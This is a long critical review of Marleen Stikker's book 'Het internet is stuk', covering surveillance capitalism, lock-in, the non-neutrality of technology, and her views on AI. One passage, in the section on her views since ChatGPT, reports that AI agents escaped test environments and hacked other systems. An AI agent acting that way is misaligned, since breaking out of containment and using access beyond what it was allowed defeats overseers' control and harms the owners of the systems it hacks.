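# Marleen Stikker's "Het internet is stuk, maar we kunnen het repareren" (2019)

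## The book and its account of how a public internet was taken over

*Het internet is stuk* (2019), by Marleen Stikker, is a Dutch book about how a few large companies gained control of the internet and how the public might win it back. Its full title means "The internet is broken, but we can repair it". Stikker, born in 1962, founded Waag, an Amsterdam institute for art, technology and society, with Caroline Nevejan in 1994. Earlier that year she had opened the Digital City (De Digitale Stad, or DDS), a free online community and gateway to the internet, and become its "mayor". She wrote the book with Thijs van Himbergen, a colleague at Waag, after appearing in 2018 on *Zomergasten*, a Dutch television programme in which one guest talks for a whole evening. Waag now offers the Dutch text as a free download on its page about the book, *The internet is broken*.

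"Het internet is stuk" has three parts. The first tells the history of the public internet from about 1993 to 2000, the second describes the internet of 2019, and the third looks at repairs over the next 25 years. The book argues throughout that people lost their privacy because companies chose to take it and governments let them, not because of anything inherent in the internet. The history supports this argument by showing that another kind of internet once existed, so the present one can't be the only kind possible. Stikker thinks it helps to realise "that we briefly lived in that world" (p. 23). She is the main source for those early years, when she was "mayor" of the Amsterdam online community De Digitale Stad, and she admits that her own experience colours the story.

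### Twenty modem lines

Stikker begins her history of the internet with the squatters, pirate broadcasters, artists and hackers of 1980s Amsterdam, and with the peace and environmental groups that were already exchanging messages over cheap dial-up networks. They wanted consumers to become producers. The internet's shared protocol suited them because any computer that used it could join without asking a central authority. The usual history instead credits entrepreneurs with turning a military network into something ordinary people could use, and the social media companies of the early 2000s with giving everyone a voice.

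Stikker first used the internet in 1991, when it was the only workable way to reach independent journalists in wartime Yugoslavia. In August 1993 she went to a hackers' camp near Lelystad to find people who would help her build an easier way to get online. She chose Hack-Tic, a hackers' magazine that also sold dial-up access through the University of Amsterdam. The service had about 500 paying users, all of whom had learned Unix commands. She borrowed the idea of a public gateway from the North American "Freenets", though she found them dull. The group chose the image of a city because anyone could play with it. She used the municipal elections due in March 1994 to pitch the project, and Amsterdam and two national ministries paid for a ten-week experiment.

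The Digital City opened on 15 January 1994 with twenty modem lines. Within a week the newspaper *Het Parool* reported that shops in a wide area around Amsterdam had run out of modems, and within a few weeks the city had nearly 10,000 residents (p. 48). The organisers cut the session limit from an hour to half an hour, but people still queued. Anyone without a computer could use one of five public terminals; the one in the city hall was popular with homeless people. Residents could visit a post office or a library and build a house. In the graphical version of 1995, if a resident ignored a home page for three months, a squatter could take over its front door on the map, though the resident kept the page.

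Two civil servants also gave the team Amsterdam's entire council information system on disk. People consulted it more than 9,000 times in the first ten weeks. The occupants of Villa Omval, a squatted building, searched it before a council debate and confronted the councillors with inconsistencies they had missed. The city still demolished the building, and Stikker claims only that access to the system caused some delay and changed what citizens could know (p. 52).

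Another decision, not to monitor users, matters more for the rest of her argument. The organisers ran the server that people dialled into, so in 1994 they could already follow what users did. They discussed doing so, decided it would be unethical, and told the police to come back with a warrant (pp. 50–51).

In *Internet Pioneer Marleen Stikker Q&A*, an interview with the British innovation foundation Nesta, Stikker calls the internet of that year "an open common where shared values thrived". By a commons she means a resource that its users maintain and govern together, and that neither a company nor the state alone owns. The Digital City was only partly a commons, because its residents built much of it but did not govern it.

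### Why the city closed

The Digital City was planned for ten weeks but ran for years, without ever having secure funding. After the first grants, it supported itself by building and hosting websites for civil-society organisations. This took time that its staff might have spent on new things for residents. Stikker says there was no public funding in the 1990s for a shared digital space that did not seek maximum profit. Venture capital was not an option because no private person owned the foundation (p. 79). She says the organisers also turned down income by choosing not to compete with XS4ALL, the access provider that grew out of Hack-Tic, and by refusing on principle to register the city's name or patent its inventions.

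Some residents wanted a say in how the Digital City was run, but the organisers were busy keeping it going and saw this as a burden. Stikker now calls this a missed opportunity. She thinks an association or cooperative, with residents as members and perhaps an elected mayor, might have worked better than a hierarchical foundation (p. 78). She left for Waag in 1996. Her successor, Joost Flint, dissolved the foundation in 2001, which saddened and baffled the residents, and a company continued with paid email and web services.

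She sees a political failure behind the closure. At the end of 1994 the Dutch cabinet published a national action plan for the "electronic highways". The plan recognised a public domain alongside the market, based on citizens' constitutional rights, for which the government bore special responsibility. According to Stikker, this promise soon disappeared from discussion, and politicians later barred the public broadcaster from developing innovative internet services (pp. 74–76).

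Part of her explanation is the "Californian ideology". Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, two British media theorists, coined the phrase in a 1995 essay for a belief that mixed cybernetics, free-market economics and the anti-state side of the counterculture. They objected that its believers presented a political preference for markets as something technology had already settled, which left voters nothing to debate. The essay found readers on Nettime, a mailing list for critics of internet culture, but never reached government decision-makers. John Perry Barlow's 1996 declaration, in which he told governments to keep out of cyberspace, spread much more widely.

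Stikker's account is persuasive as intellectual history but weaker as an explanation of Dutch policy, because she identifies no minister or official whom the Californian ideology influenced. She also mentions that the Netherlands was handing energy, telecoms, public transport and health care to the market in the same decade (p. 82), so the government hardly needed that ideology to do the same with the internet.

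The Digital City shows that public money could start a public network and that people wanted one before companies offered much. It does not show that more money would have kept its users. The Freenets that Stikker took as her model had a similar problem. The first, in Cleveland, closed in 1999, after commercial access had become cheap and easy. By 2000 the Dutch web had grown from a handful of sites to half a million, and users who could get a home page anywhere had less reason to stay in the Digital City. Wikipedia is the best evidence for her view that a public internet could have lasted. It started in 2001, the year the Digital City closed, and has survived on donations without selling advertisements or its readers' data. But it is only one service on an otherwise largely commercial internet.

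Stikker writes that the home computer became part of the network when the World Wide Web arrived. Before that, it had only dialled into an intermediate machine. She says the change made the computer's user "inherently vulnerable" to surveillance (p. 55). This wording seems to conflict with her insistence that the loss of privacy was not inherent. Perhaps she means that the web made spying easier, but someone still had to decide to do it.

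### From a weather forecast to an auction

Stikker's account of that decision relies on Shoshana Zuboff, the American scholar who popularised the term "surveillance capitalism" in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). The term describes a market in which firms profit by collecting data on behaviour to predict and steer what people do. Zuboff dates its rise to 2001–2004, when Google began using people's search histories to match advertisements to them without telling them. She considers the old warning that users of a free service are the product too weak, and compares users to the carcass that poachers leave behind after taking the ivory.

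Stikker uses the example of a weather app to explain how this works (pp. 97–99). Seven million people install it, and a million and a half of them agree to share their location "anonymously". The company then knows where they are even when the app is closed. Somebody combines the locations with data from a walking app and from social media, which reveal users' fitness, family and politics. The phone's tilt sensor shows whether its owner is lying down, and small radio beacons in a supermarket record how long the phone stays near the cold meats. Together, the data are enough to identify a person. When that person next opens a website, an automated auction offers the profile to hundreds of advertisers and other parties within milliseconds, a practice known as real-time bidding.

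This is the best-supported step in the book's account of the takeover. The example is a composite, and no real app does everything in it, but later regulatory decisions support its parts. In 2022 Belgium's data protection authority ruled that the consent system behind much of Europe's real-time bidding broke privacy law. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission barred the data broker X-Mode, and its successor Outlogic, from selling sensitive location data.

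### Data as security

The next step in the argument concerns money, and it is the most original and the shakiest. Stikker explains that a bank creates new money when it makes a loan, by entering the same amount on both sides of its balance sheet, and does not first need a saver's deposit. The main limit on lending is belief that the borrower will repay. If bankers and investors believe that data are gold, lending billions to the firms that collect them looks rational, even when those firms lose billions. The firms, of which Uber is her main example, can then sell below cost, drive out local competitors and hope for a monopoly. The investors get their money back only if the data eventually become profitable, so data *must* become gold, and people's privacy serves as security for the investment (pp. 112–117).

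This gives the financial world a reason to dislike strict privacy law. Ordinary people have the same reason, she adds, because their pension funds invest in the same companies.

Two steps in this argument are weak. Stikker treats the European Commission's estimate that data are worth 140 billion euros as permission to borrow against people's private lives, but a few pages earlier she says the figure was for better access to *government* data, such as maps and weather statistics (p. 111). Uber also raised most of its early money by selling shares to investors, including SoftBank and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, rather than from new money created by banks.

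Stikker wrote that Uber and Airbnb were losing billions with no prospect of profit "in the short term" (p. 146). This exaggerated Airbnb's losses, which its later share prospectus put at about 17 million dollars for 2018. Uber did lose 8.5 billion dollars in 2019, and it made its first annual operating profit as a listed company, about 1.1 billion, in 2023. Her claim about Uber therefore holds on a strict reading, since four years is not the short term. Uber reported net income of 9.9 billion for 2024, though most of that came from a one-off tax benefit. Its business fits her surrounding theory about cashing in on data less well, because it earns mainly from its cut of rides and meals. Advertising, the part of the business closest to that theory, was bringing in around 1.5 billion dollars a year in 2025, compared with total revenue of 44 billion in 2024.

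Stikker seems right that investors pay for years of losses to win a dominant position, but her claim that the reward is data looks wrong for Uber, or at least premature. Such bets can also fail. WeWork, the office-rental company she names as another of SoftBank's bets, went bankrupt in November 2023.

### The tractor its owner may not repair

Lock-in is dependence on a supplier that leaves the user no workable alternative. Stikker's example is a John Deere tractor. The farmer pays 80,000 euros and in effect gets only the wheels and the steering wheel, because John Deere still owns the software that runs the machine (p. 143). The licence forbids him to repair the tractor himself, so when it breaks down he has to have it hauled to an approved garage, where he pays a fee and loses working days. Sensors also send data about his soil and harvest to the suppliers, who use it to build models he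 does not control. Stikker sees the same dependence in town halls that cannot run their administration without one vendor, and in schools tied to their pupil-tracking software.

American regulators have since accepted much of this complaint. In January 2023 John Deere signed a memorandum with the main US farmers' federation promising better access to repair tools. Colorado gave farmers a legal right to repair from January 2024. A year later the Federal Trade Commission, with Illinois and Minnesota, sued the company, alleging that it kept the only fully working repair software for its own dealers. In July 2025 John Deere began selling owners a more capable diagnostic tool that lets them do more of the repairs themselves, for an annual subscription of 195 dollars per machine. Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has entitled users of connected machines to the data those machines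 produce.

Her supporting details are less reliable. She attributes John Deere's 26 per cent rise in revenue in 2018 to the repair model, but a good part of that growth came from its purchase of Wirtgen, a German maker of road-building machines. She also writes that Monsanto builds a countdown clock into its seed. Researchers did patent sterile-seed technology, but Monsanto promised in 1999 not to commercialise it, and no company has sold it. Instead, patents and contracts stop farmers from replanting. These would have supported her argument better, since they restrict farmers in the same way as the tractor's licence.

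### Sovereignty, and who gave it away

Stikker traces the loss of what she calls digital sovereignty to these three mechanisms. The term covers people's right to act lawfully online without answering to anyone, to manage their own data and to be free of manipulation. It also covers the right of cities to control their own information and of nations to protect their democracies (p. 15). She distinguishes this from the sovereignty of people who want no state at all, and says digital sovereignty can exist only in a strong democracy.

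The profile that an advertising auction passes around is a second identity that acts in a person's name and that the person cannot correct. Lock-in keeps people from leaving, and investors' need for a return works against any law that would let them leave. Stikker's best comparison is with Dutch guardianship law. In 2016 some 326,000 adults in the Netherlands had a court-ordered guardian, administrator or mentor, and in each case a judge had to rule first. Online, she writes, people have collectively put themselves under administrators with no judge and no supervision (pp. 141–142).

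Stikker holds internet users partly responsible. She opens with the 2013 slogan "You broke the Internet", which hackers aimed at the American intelligence services and also at everyone who clicks "accept" and says they have nothing to hide. She argues that people who are jointly responsible can also change course together (pp. 11–12). She is harsher on governments, which she says watched citizens when they should have been protecting them. She cites the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, the Dutch intelligence law that took effect in May 2018 although voters had rejected it in an advisory referendum, and a Dutch police face-recognition database covering 1.3 million people (pp. 103–106).

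The blame on users is hard to reconcile with the rest of the book. Stikker reports a calculation that reading all the terms people agree to would take 76 days a year, and she doubts that such agreement counts as consent (p. 99). She also finds it natural that people expect the state to check their apps as it checks their food (p. 93). People who could not have known what they were agreeing to bear very little of the blame. The term "sovereignty" is also a problem, because a nation that wants to protect its democracy may want to read its citizens' messages. Stikker sees this danger in practice but offers no rule for deciding whose sovereignty should take priority.

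### The case against Zuboff

Because the book borrows so much from Zuboff, objections to her theory also apply to it. Evgeny Morozov, a left-wing critic of the technology industry, argues in "Capitalism's New Clothes", a 2019 review in *The Baffler*, that Zuboff mistakes ordinary capitalism for a new and deviant kind. He considers her argument circular because she explains data harvesting by the imperatives of surveillance capitalism, then uses data harvesting as evidence for those imperatives. A simpler hypothesis is that firms want profit and market power, and collect data where that helps. If he is right, a company could stop spying and still squeeze its workers and suppliers.

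Morozov's criticism applies less to Stikker than to Zuboff, because Stikker blames shareholder value and venture capital throughout and wants a different economy as well as better privacy law. It does apply where she treats data as the hidden purpose of everything, as when she writes that the companies behind shared electric scooters have no interest in the rental income (p. 146). Uber's accounts support Morozov on this point.

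Cory Doctorow, a writer and digital-rights campaigner, made a different objection in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), arguing that Zuboff believes the industry's sales talk. Advertising companies tell their customers that they can control minds, and critics repeat the claim as a warning. Doctorow thinks the companies are good at finding people who might want something, and at lying to them, but that most persuasion techniques wear off. He argues that their real power is monopoly. A dominant search engine can influence people simply by deciding which answers they see, and monopoly profits pay for the lobbying that keeps privacy laws weak. His remedies are antitrust enforcement and rules that let rival services connect to the big ones.

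Stikker's example of The Spinner is open to this objection. For 49 dollars, the service offered to show disguised articles to a chosen person until he proposed marriage or quit his job. She quotes its promises and concludes that now "we can all play our own little Brexit" (p. 96), but gives no evidence that it ever worked. Elsewhere she is rightly scornful of firms that claim to read emotions from faces, so it is odd that she is less sceptical of firms that claim to persuade people.

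This matters most in the case of Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained the Facebook data of up to 87 million people. Stikker writes that the scandal "has shown" that elections can be influenced by such profiling (p. 84), but it did not show this. When the British data protection regulator closed its investigation in October 2020, it reported that the firm had mostly used widely available techniques and that the firm's own staff had doubted some of its public claims. The regulator found no significant involvement in the Brexit referendum beyond early enquiries. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average persuasive effect of zero in US general elections. There is some contrary evidence from commerce.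 In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Sandra Matz and colleagues found that advertisements matched to personality produced up to 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched ones. But few people who see an advertisement buy anything, so the absolute effect is small, and findings about purchases may not apply to votes.

Stikker can answer that much of the harm she describes does not depend on persuasion working. She points out that the profile often fails to match the person (p. 140). A landlord or an insurer who acts on a false profile can do damage without changing anybody's mind. The Facebook users whose data went to Cambridge Analytica had lost control of that data whether or not the company changed any votes.

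## Why Stikker says technology is never neutral, and what she says of AI

Stikker blames the loss of privacy on choices that companies made. In the middle of the book (pp. 132–139), she argues against a common defence of these companies, that technology is neutral. On this view, a database does whatever its user wants, so the user is to blame for any harm. Stikker has to answer this defence because asking the public to help design technology would make little sense if the design made no difference.

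### The saw and the arithmetic game

Stikker argues that even a saw is not neutral. People usually conclude that it is, because one person builds a house with it, a murderer in a horror film cuts up a body with it, and nobody blames the saw. But no one can caress another person with a saw, whatever they intend, because its teeth are sharp and its steel is cold (p. 133).

Her next premise is that somebody designed the saw for a task. All technology has a purpose, she says, and every design involves decisions about who will use it, who pays and where the raw materials come from. She borrows two questions from the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt: "What are we optimising for?" and "Who defines success?" Buyers must get some benefit from a new product or they wouldn't want it, but she thinks designers mainly serve the parties with a stake in it (p. 134). So the decision that matters is which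 technology to build, and she wants future users to take part in that decision. She thinks the Netherlands already has plenty of ethics committees, but they give their opinion only after somebody else has decided (p. 135).

Stikker conflates three claims that differ a lot in strength. The first, which she illustrates with a saw, is that a thing's properties make some uses easy and others impossible. Hardly anyone denies this. The second is that things embody values. Her example is Rekentuin, a game in which Dutch primary-school children do sums against a clock and win medals. She thinks it teaches them to associate arithmetic with stress. That is plausible, but she cites no study of children who play it. The third is that technology expresses its makers' view of the world, and that every technology carries the human assumption that the earth is there for us to use (pp. 135–136). If every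 technology carries this assumption, so does the Digital City, and the claim can't help anyone choose between a good design and a bad one.

Data involve similar choices. If a database offers only "heterosexual", "homosexual" and "bisexual", its designer has decided both that it should hold this information and how people may describe themselves (pp. 138–139). Stikker also cites a figure from Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). Florida drivers with a clean record and poor credit paid on average 1,552 dollars more for car insurance than drivers with excellent credit and a conviction for drunk driving (p. 138).

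She tells this story just after citing the programmers' rule "garbage in, garbage out", but the credit scores weren't bad data. In 2007 the US Federal Trade Commission found that they do help to predict insurance claims. The better objection is that a careful driver shouldn't pay more for being poor, which concerns what the insurer was optimising for. A Dutch case supports her more directly. In July 2020 the country's data protection authority found that the tax office's software had used nationality as a factor in picking childcare-benefit claims for extra checks, and called this unlawful and discriminatory.

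### Two travellers, one card

Stikker's most detailed example is the Dutch public transport card, the OV-chipkaart. Several people could travel together on the paper strip ticket it replaced, but each traveller needs their own chip card. She calls it an "antisocial card" (p. 134). She says the list of requirements left out people who travel together because transport companies and governments were looking after their own interests. She adds that London's Oyster card shows a digital card can cover several people at once.

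It does not show this. Transport for London requires every passenger to have a separate card. People may lend a pay-as-you-go Oyster card to a friend, but they may also lend an anonymous Dutch card. Both systems record where a traveller gets on and off, so on the underground a second tap would normally end the first journey instead of paying for a companion.

Denmark would have been a better example. Its Rejsekort also charged by distance, with a tap at each end, but a traveller could check in companions on the same card at special readers. Dutch designers could therefore have kept shared travel, and Stikker's main point still holds. Her account of their motives is less well supported, because she quotes no document showing why they left it out. Since 2023 passengers in the Netherlands have also been able to check in with a bank card, but they still need one each.

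### Whether things can hold values

Joseph Pitt, an American philosopher of technology, denies that artefacts contain values. In *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014), he treats values as something that moves people to act and asks where anyone could find them in an object, since a person who inspects a bridge sees stone and pavement. He adds that a bridge involves so many people with different aims that nobody could say whose values it ought to contain.

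Stikker could reply that saws are for cutting, though nobody can see a saw's purpose either. But she doesn't need to win this argument. Even if Pitt is right that the only values involved in the transport card belonged to the people who ordered it, passengers would still have to live with the result for years, which is reason enough to ask them first. Her own view of AI is close to Pitt's "people kill". If people lose their jobs to AI, she writes, its owners have that on their conscience, since AI has none (p. 123).

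The German sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed the best-known example of a political artefact, which comes from *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) by the political theorist Langdon Winner. Winner wrote that the New York planner Robert Moses built bridges over Long Island's parkways too low for buses, which kept poor and black people away from the beach. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), Joerges pointed out that the law already kept buses off parkways and that other roads led to the beach. He concluded that a structure gets its power from the rules and authority around it. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning, later measured the bridges and found them more than a foot lower on average than those on two comparable parkways. Moses may well have wanted to keep poor and black people away, then, even if the bridges did little to stop them.

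Like Winner's bridges, Stikker's Oyster card example draws a neat contrast between designs, but the contrast fails when checked against the rules. Her general claim doesn't depend on the example, but readers have good reason to check the others she gives.

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek offers her a better position. In *Moralizing Technology* (2011) he argues that technologies mediate what people perceive and do, so responsibility lies with people and things together. His main example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The scan presents the fetus as a possible patient, separate from the mother, and makes expectant parents decide what to do about a bad result, though no engineer had to intend these effects. Verbeek's account would let Stikker say that design matters morally and drop the idea that each device expresses its makers' worldview.

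Accepting this would weaken Stikker's argument, though, because deciding well beforehand isn't enough if important effects appear only in use. David Collingridge described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology but don't know what it will do, and by the time they know, it has become hard to change. Committees that judge a technology afterwards need the power to stop it, and Stikker is too quick to dismiss them.

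### A protocol that served both sides

The internet is the hardest case for Stikker's claim that technology is never neutral. She writes that a protocol's design determines who controls distribution (p. 28). Under TCP/IP, the internet's shared protocol, computers cut a message into packets that can take different routes, and the machines along the way pass them on without regard to their content. Stikker says it soon became clear that this threatened "centralised power and institutions" (p. 32), but Google and Facebook built their monopolies on the same protocol.

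Stikker partly recognizes the difficulty. At a conference in Prague in May 1994, people from China and the Middle East told her they wanted to admit only the "best" of the internet, and she remarks that central authority could just as well use the internet as an instrument. She also gives individuals some of the credit for the internet's openness. Rob Blokzijl, who was responsible for an important router in Amsterdam, could in principle have intercepted or blocked traffic but chose not to (p. 31).

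The simplest explanation is that TCP/IP has no rules about what people build on top of it, so a future monopolist could use it as freely as a hackers' collective could. This openness helped newcomers but didn't prevent one of them from becoming dominant. The protocol also offered no common way to find people, prove who they were or pay them, so companies supplied these things and kept the customers.

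Its makers' intentions explain even less. Paul Baran, the American engineer whose diagrams Stikker reprints, wanted a network that could survive a nuclear attack (p. 29), and Amsterdam's activists used his idea to publish without asking anyone's permission. The properties of the protocol mattered in both cases, but nobody could have predicted the internet of 2019 from Baran's intentions.

### "Statistics on steroids"

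Stikker begins her discussion of AI by distinguishing narrow AI from general AI. Narrow AI performs one closely defined task, such as chess, as well as a person or better. General AI would equal or surpass people, and would be able to reason, move and be aware of itself. Stikker says it "exists only in science-fiction films" (p. 120). She borrows the American data journalist Meredith Broussard's description of narrow AI as "statistics on steroids", and adds that extra sensors give computers more input without making them essentially smarter (p. 121).

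This described AI fairly in 2019 but was a poor guide to what came next. Specialists did little better at predicting it. In VU Amsterdam's *The Open AI party is over, for now* (2025), the AI professor Frank van Harmelen recalls that ChatGPT left him and his colleagues "dumbfounded", and says he gave up forecasting on the day it appeared. In June 2026 the Dutch state secretary Aerdts told parliament in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026) that AI is gradually getting better at more and more tasks. Parliament had asked what the state would do if AI became smarter than people, which Stikker's book treats as a subject for Hollywood films.

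Mathematics gives the clearest evidence against her. By July 2026, work with the AI model Fable had produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" (July 2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. "Statistics" may still describe how engineers train such a model, but it is a very poor guide to what the model can do. Stikker could save her sentence by insisting that general AI doesn't exist until a machine is aware of itself, but that wouldn't make her account any more useful.

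She also argues that nobody can say what artificial intelligence is while scientists disagree about intelligence (p. 122). Eleven Dutch academics and writers made a similar point in a letter to Vrij Nederland in September 2026, after a television commentator had talked about the chance that AI would wipe out humanity. They followed the philosopher Mary Midgley in arguing that intelligence is not a single measurable property, so "smarter than humans" has no single meaning. Stikker did not sign the letter. The point about the word is sound, but whether an AI's counterexample in algebra is correct does not depend on how intelligence is defined.

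### Black boxes and their owners

Stikker's stronger complaint is that developers build almost all AI as a black box. They hide the input, the code is unreadable, and neither the machine nor the researcher can properly explain a decision (p. 121). Secrecy and the inability to explain decisions are separate problems, though she treats them as one. Companies choose to keep their data and code secret, and lawmakers can order them to disclose more. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training data.

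The other problem remains even after full disclosure, because anyone can download some models and inspect every number in them, and still not know why they gave a particular answer. Stikker mocks computer scientists for accepting this and suggests they have invented their own "dark matter" to impress physicists (p. 122). That was unfair even in 2019, because the American defence research agency DARPA had been funding work on explainable AI since 2017.

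The opacity matters less when people can check the result. They can check a counterexample in algebra without knowing how the model found it. But a family that loses its childcare benefit has no comparable test, and needs to know the reasons to appeal. In SIDN's 2018 interview *Now's the time to step up the fight*, Stikker asked companies to open their algorithms at least to an impartial arbiter. She also said that algorithms should not decide who is suitable for a job, who is entitled to a benefit or who has priority on the road. Her argument holds however capable AI becomes, because a more accurate system can still leave people with no explanation and nobody to hold responsible.

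On work, she similarly argues that people should watch the companies that use AI to profit at their workers' expense, rather than ask whether it will become smarter than us (p. 123). Dutch trade unions have since moved closer to her position. In a column for the economics journal *ESB*, Boumans (2026) writes that they first demanded protection from digital surveillance and a right to human intervention when a computer cuts someone's hours. They now also want society to share in the productivity gains, partly through collective agreements.

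Still, she is wrong to dismiss the question of what AI can do. Owners decide whether to replace their staff, but AI's capabilities determine how many they could replace.

### Faces and cars

Stikker's criticism of emotion recognition has held up well. Firms were selling software that claimed to read feelings from faces, for use in marketing, crowd control and hiring, in a market worth almost 4 billion dollars (p. 123). Stikker cites *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of the research by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, which found that people scowl for many reasons other than anger and are often angry without scowling. She exaggerates when she says that there is no basis for inferring emotions from muscle movements, because the review also found that angry people scowl more often than chance would predict, though this link is far too weak to justify rejecting a job applicant.

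European lawmakers reached much the same view, citing doubts about the science in the preamble to the AI Act. If faces don't reliably show feelings, faster computers won't fix software that reads only faces. Since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that infer emotions from faces, voices or other bodily data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Other uses, in shops for example, remain legal under conditions. The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job applicants, and employers are using much more AI in recruitment, including virtual recruiters that conduct video interviews, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026).

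Stikker was most clearly wrong about self-driving cars. She wrote that they worked only in controlled settings such as a stretch of test motorway, that towns would have to put sensors in everything, and that people in the car would always have to keep their hands near the wheel (pp. 126–128). In October 2020 Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. It has since expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other American cities. The cars carry their own sensors, though they also rely on detailed maps and on staff who can advise them remotely. They still have trouble with unexpected events. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, some of them stopped and blocked streets.

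She was right in 2019 that nobody had driven enough kilometres to prove these cars safer, but that has since changed for injuries. In a study published in 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. The researchers work for the company, and the distance was too short to compare deaths, which in the United States occur at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that these cars are "unworkable".

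Stikker also calculates that the 100 million lines of code in an average car contain between 10,000 and 1.5 million errors (p. 130). That would show that machines are fallible, but for road safety they should be compared with human drivers, whose many kinds of failure she lists herself.

Parts of her case still hold. She warns that people are bad at supervising a machine that mostly works, and mentions a friend whom the police fined for sending messages in his Tesla (p. 129). In 2024 the American road safety regulator reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused Tesla's Autopilot, which needs such supervision. Her concern about traffic also applies to safer robotaxis, since they take up just as much road. She expects cheap taxis on demand to add traffic, as she says Uber did, because people will take them instead of walking, cycling or using public transport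 (p. 126).

### Her views since ChatGPT

Stikker's view of what AI is stayed the same after ChatGPT appeared. When HUMAN asked her in July 2023 about the worry that AI would soon lead a life of its own, she called it "nonsense" (*Het is tijd om van onze techno-angst af te komen*, 2023). That September she explained her view at more length in *Education sector should demand compensation from AI companies*, an interview with Cursor, the magazine of Eindhoven's technical university. She said that AI is "computing" and that a language model produces text with no real meaning, a kind of *Reader's Digest* of its sources. She considered talk of human extinction mostly advertising. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was touring Europe to call for regulation while his company lobbied against the European AI law.

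The charge of hypocrisy doesn't settle whether the warning is true. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers behind modern AI, had left Google a few months earlier so that he could speak freely about the same danger. Later events make it harder to dismiss the warning as "nonsense". According to a Reuters report of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to the letter to Vrij Nederland, which discussed the OpenAI case in September, such an incident is a long way from a machine that wants to escape, and people can monitor network traffic and shut it off. The letter may be right that the agent didn't want to escape, but an agent can do damage outside its test environment without wanting anything. That is consistent with Stikker's own argument about machines without a conscience.

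Her other complaints in 2023 were about power. Only a few private companies could afford to build these models, and they had taken other people's work to build them, including text from Waag's website, whose licence prohibited commercial use. She wanted universities to explore a claim for damages. In a foreword to an essay by Schwarz, she and Max Kortlande argue that the forecasts of men like Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg help bring about the future they predict. In June 2025 she again discussed the ideology and money behind AI, and its harm to the climate, in a radio discussion of Altman's biography, summarised in Waag's *Marleen Stikker talks AI on NPO Radio 1*. In their advice for the formation of a Dutch government, Waag's *Responsible and sustainable digitisation instead of a narrow focus on AI*, she, Roel Dobbe and Daniel Mügge wrote that the AI economy must serve society, "not the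 other way around".

Others have since taken up the political half of her view. Paul Verhagen, a data scientist and geopolitical analyst, told NPO Radio 1's *'Onevenredig' veel aandacht voor doemscenario's AI* in September 2026 that the fundamental problem is the lack of democratic control over technology. Member of parliament Dassen, in *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, complains that AI is developing far faster than democratic control, and that concrete proposals to promote or regulate it are largely missing. He also compares AI to a tsunami, the sort of language Stikker objects to, since AI, unlike a tsunami, is made by people.

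In 2019 Stikker complained that ethics committees came too late, but she has since changed her position. In Cursor she said that she did not want a ban on AI, and asked why companies could release it without the monitored trials that a new medicine must pass. She listed an ethics committee among the things that protect patients, along with a long trial, careful monitoring and supervisory bodies. Like an ethics committee, a medicines regulator judges a product that somebody else has already designed, but the regulator can keep that product off the market.

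## The repairs: public values, open design and commons

The third part of the book is about who should supply better products, since a regulator can keep bad ones off the market but can't supply better ones itself. Stikker admits that the promise in her subtitle is a bit of a boast (p. 167). She writes that there is no quick fix because people would have to change both how they design technology and how the economy works (p. 16). She told Nesta that the repair would take another 25 years. Her programme is more a long list of things to start on than a plan, and it ranges from easy steps, such as leaving the group chat, to enormous ones, such as no longer running the economy for shareholders.

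### Values, and who settles them

Stikker first names privacy and equal access as public values (p. 171), and later adds openness, storing data in many places instead of one, and transparent management (p. 224). She doesn't insist on one list. She says the makers of a new system should write down their aims before they build anything, and could start from human rights or the United Nations' development goals. Everyone affected should then have a say, so that the client and the shareholders don't decide alone (p. 225).

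Her main example is Tada, a manifesto that the Amsterdam Economic Board, Waag and other partners wrote in 2018 (pp. 197–198). Its six principles for a digital city are to include everyone, give residents control, put people before algorithms, let residents help shape the technology and monitor its effects, be open about what data the city collects, and treat those data as common property. Eighty-six companies and institutions signed it.

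But two of Tada's principles conflict. One gives people the right to be digitally forgotten, and the other lets everyone use the data that organisations collect about the city. A resident who wants her movements erased and a researcher who wants a complete traffic record can both appeal to Tada, which says only that "we" will make agreements about this together. Stikker offers no rule for deciding between them. *Principles of Stacktivism*, an essay in the journal *tripleC*, casts doubt on whether agreement is possible at all. According to the essay, the internet's engineers used to work by consensus, but now "there is no more consensus".

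Her most practical answer is in her description of Mastodon, a social network of many small linked sites (pp. 233–234). Each site moderates its own members, so people who disagree can join different ones. This partly worked in July 2019, when the far-right network Gab moved to Mastodon's software. Mastodon's developers couldn't stop Gab, because anyone may copy open code, but many other sites refused to connect to it. But separation doesn't help with something a country has only one of, such as its official login.

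### Who was missing from the table

That login, DigiD, is also Stikker's best example of how design goes wrong (pp. 199–202). She and her colleague Tom Demeyer looked into who had designed it. Web shops, the tax office and the makers of cards and card readers had taken part, but nobody had represented the citizen. The designers had tested whether people could use the login, but they hadn't started from citizens' interests.

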